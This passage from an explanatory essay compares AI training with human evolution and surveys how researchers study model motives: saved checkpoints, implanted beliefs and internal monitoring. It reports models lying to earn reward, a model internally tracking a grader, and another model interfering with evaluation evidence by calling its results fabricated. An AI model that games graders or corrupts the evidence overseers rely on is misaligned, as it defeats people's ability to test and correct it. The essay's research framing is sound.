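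Developers who expect good behaviour in testing to continue elsewhere are assuming something about the model's inclinations, whether or not they use the word "motive". If "behaviour" includes everything a model would do in every possible situation, as in Hubinger's definition, the two sides have very little left to disagree about. But nobody can observe a model in every situation, and a claim about motives is useful because it predicts behaviour in the untested ones.

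A model's motive also matters for deciding how to fix it. If a model lies because it has misunderstood its instructions, showing it more examples of honesty should help. Højmark and colleagues warn that if it lies because it expects a reward, the same examples might only teach it which situations reward honesty. But developers may not be able to choose the motive directly. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, urges humility about predicting the effects of training that targets motives instead of actions.

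### Experiments that nobody can do on a species

Human evolution happened once, and biologists can't rerun it to see what people would have wanted if contraception had existed 100,000 years ago. AI researchers can save copies of a model as it trains and compare them, as they did with o3. They can also train new models with one thing changed, as Brown and Young did with their small agents. Repeating a large model's training costs far more, which is one reason the evidence on o3 comes from a single run.

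Researchers can also change one belief in a copy of an AI system and keep almost everything else the same. With people, they have to rely on natural experiments such as the kibbutzim, and the people in them may differ from everyone else in other ways.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of a sample of training exercises, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though the task hadn't mentioned grading and the model hadn't written about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern that represented the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is evidence that the pattern had helped cause the original behaviour. Brain scans can't yet show whether a thought about descendants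 caused parents to have another child.

Models can also interfere with the evidence in a way that human ancestors couldn't, since nobody before Darwin could have had more children in order to look well adapted. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's simulated exercises that the results it was getting were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their replays of the incident because they couldn't trust the comparison. Implanted beliefs may also stop working if future models learn to recognise them.
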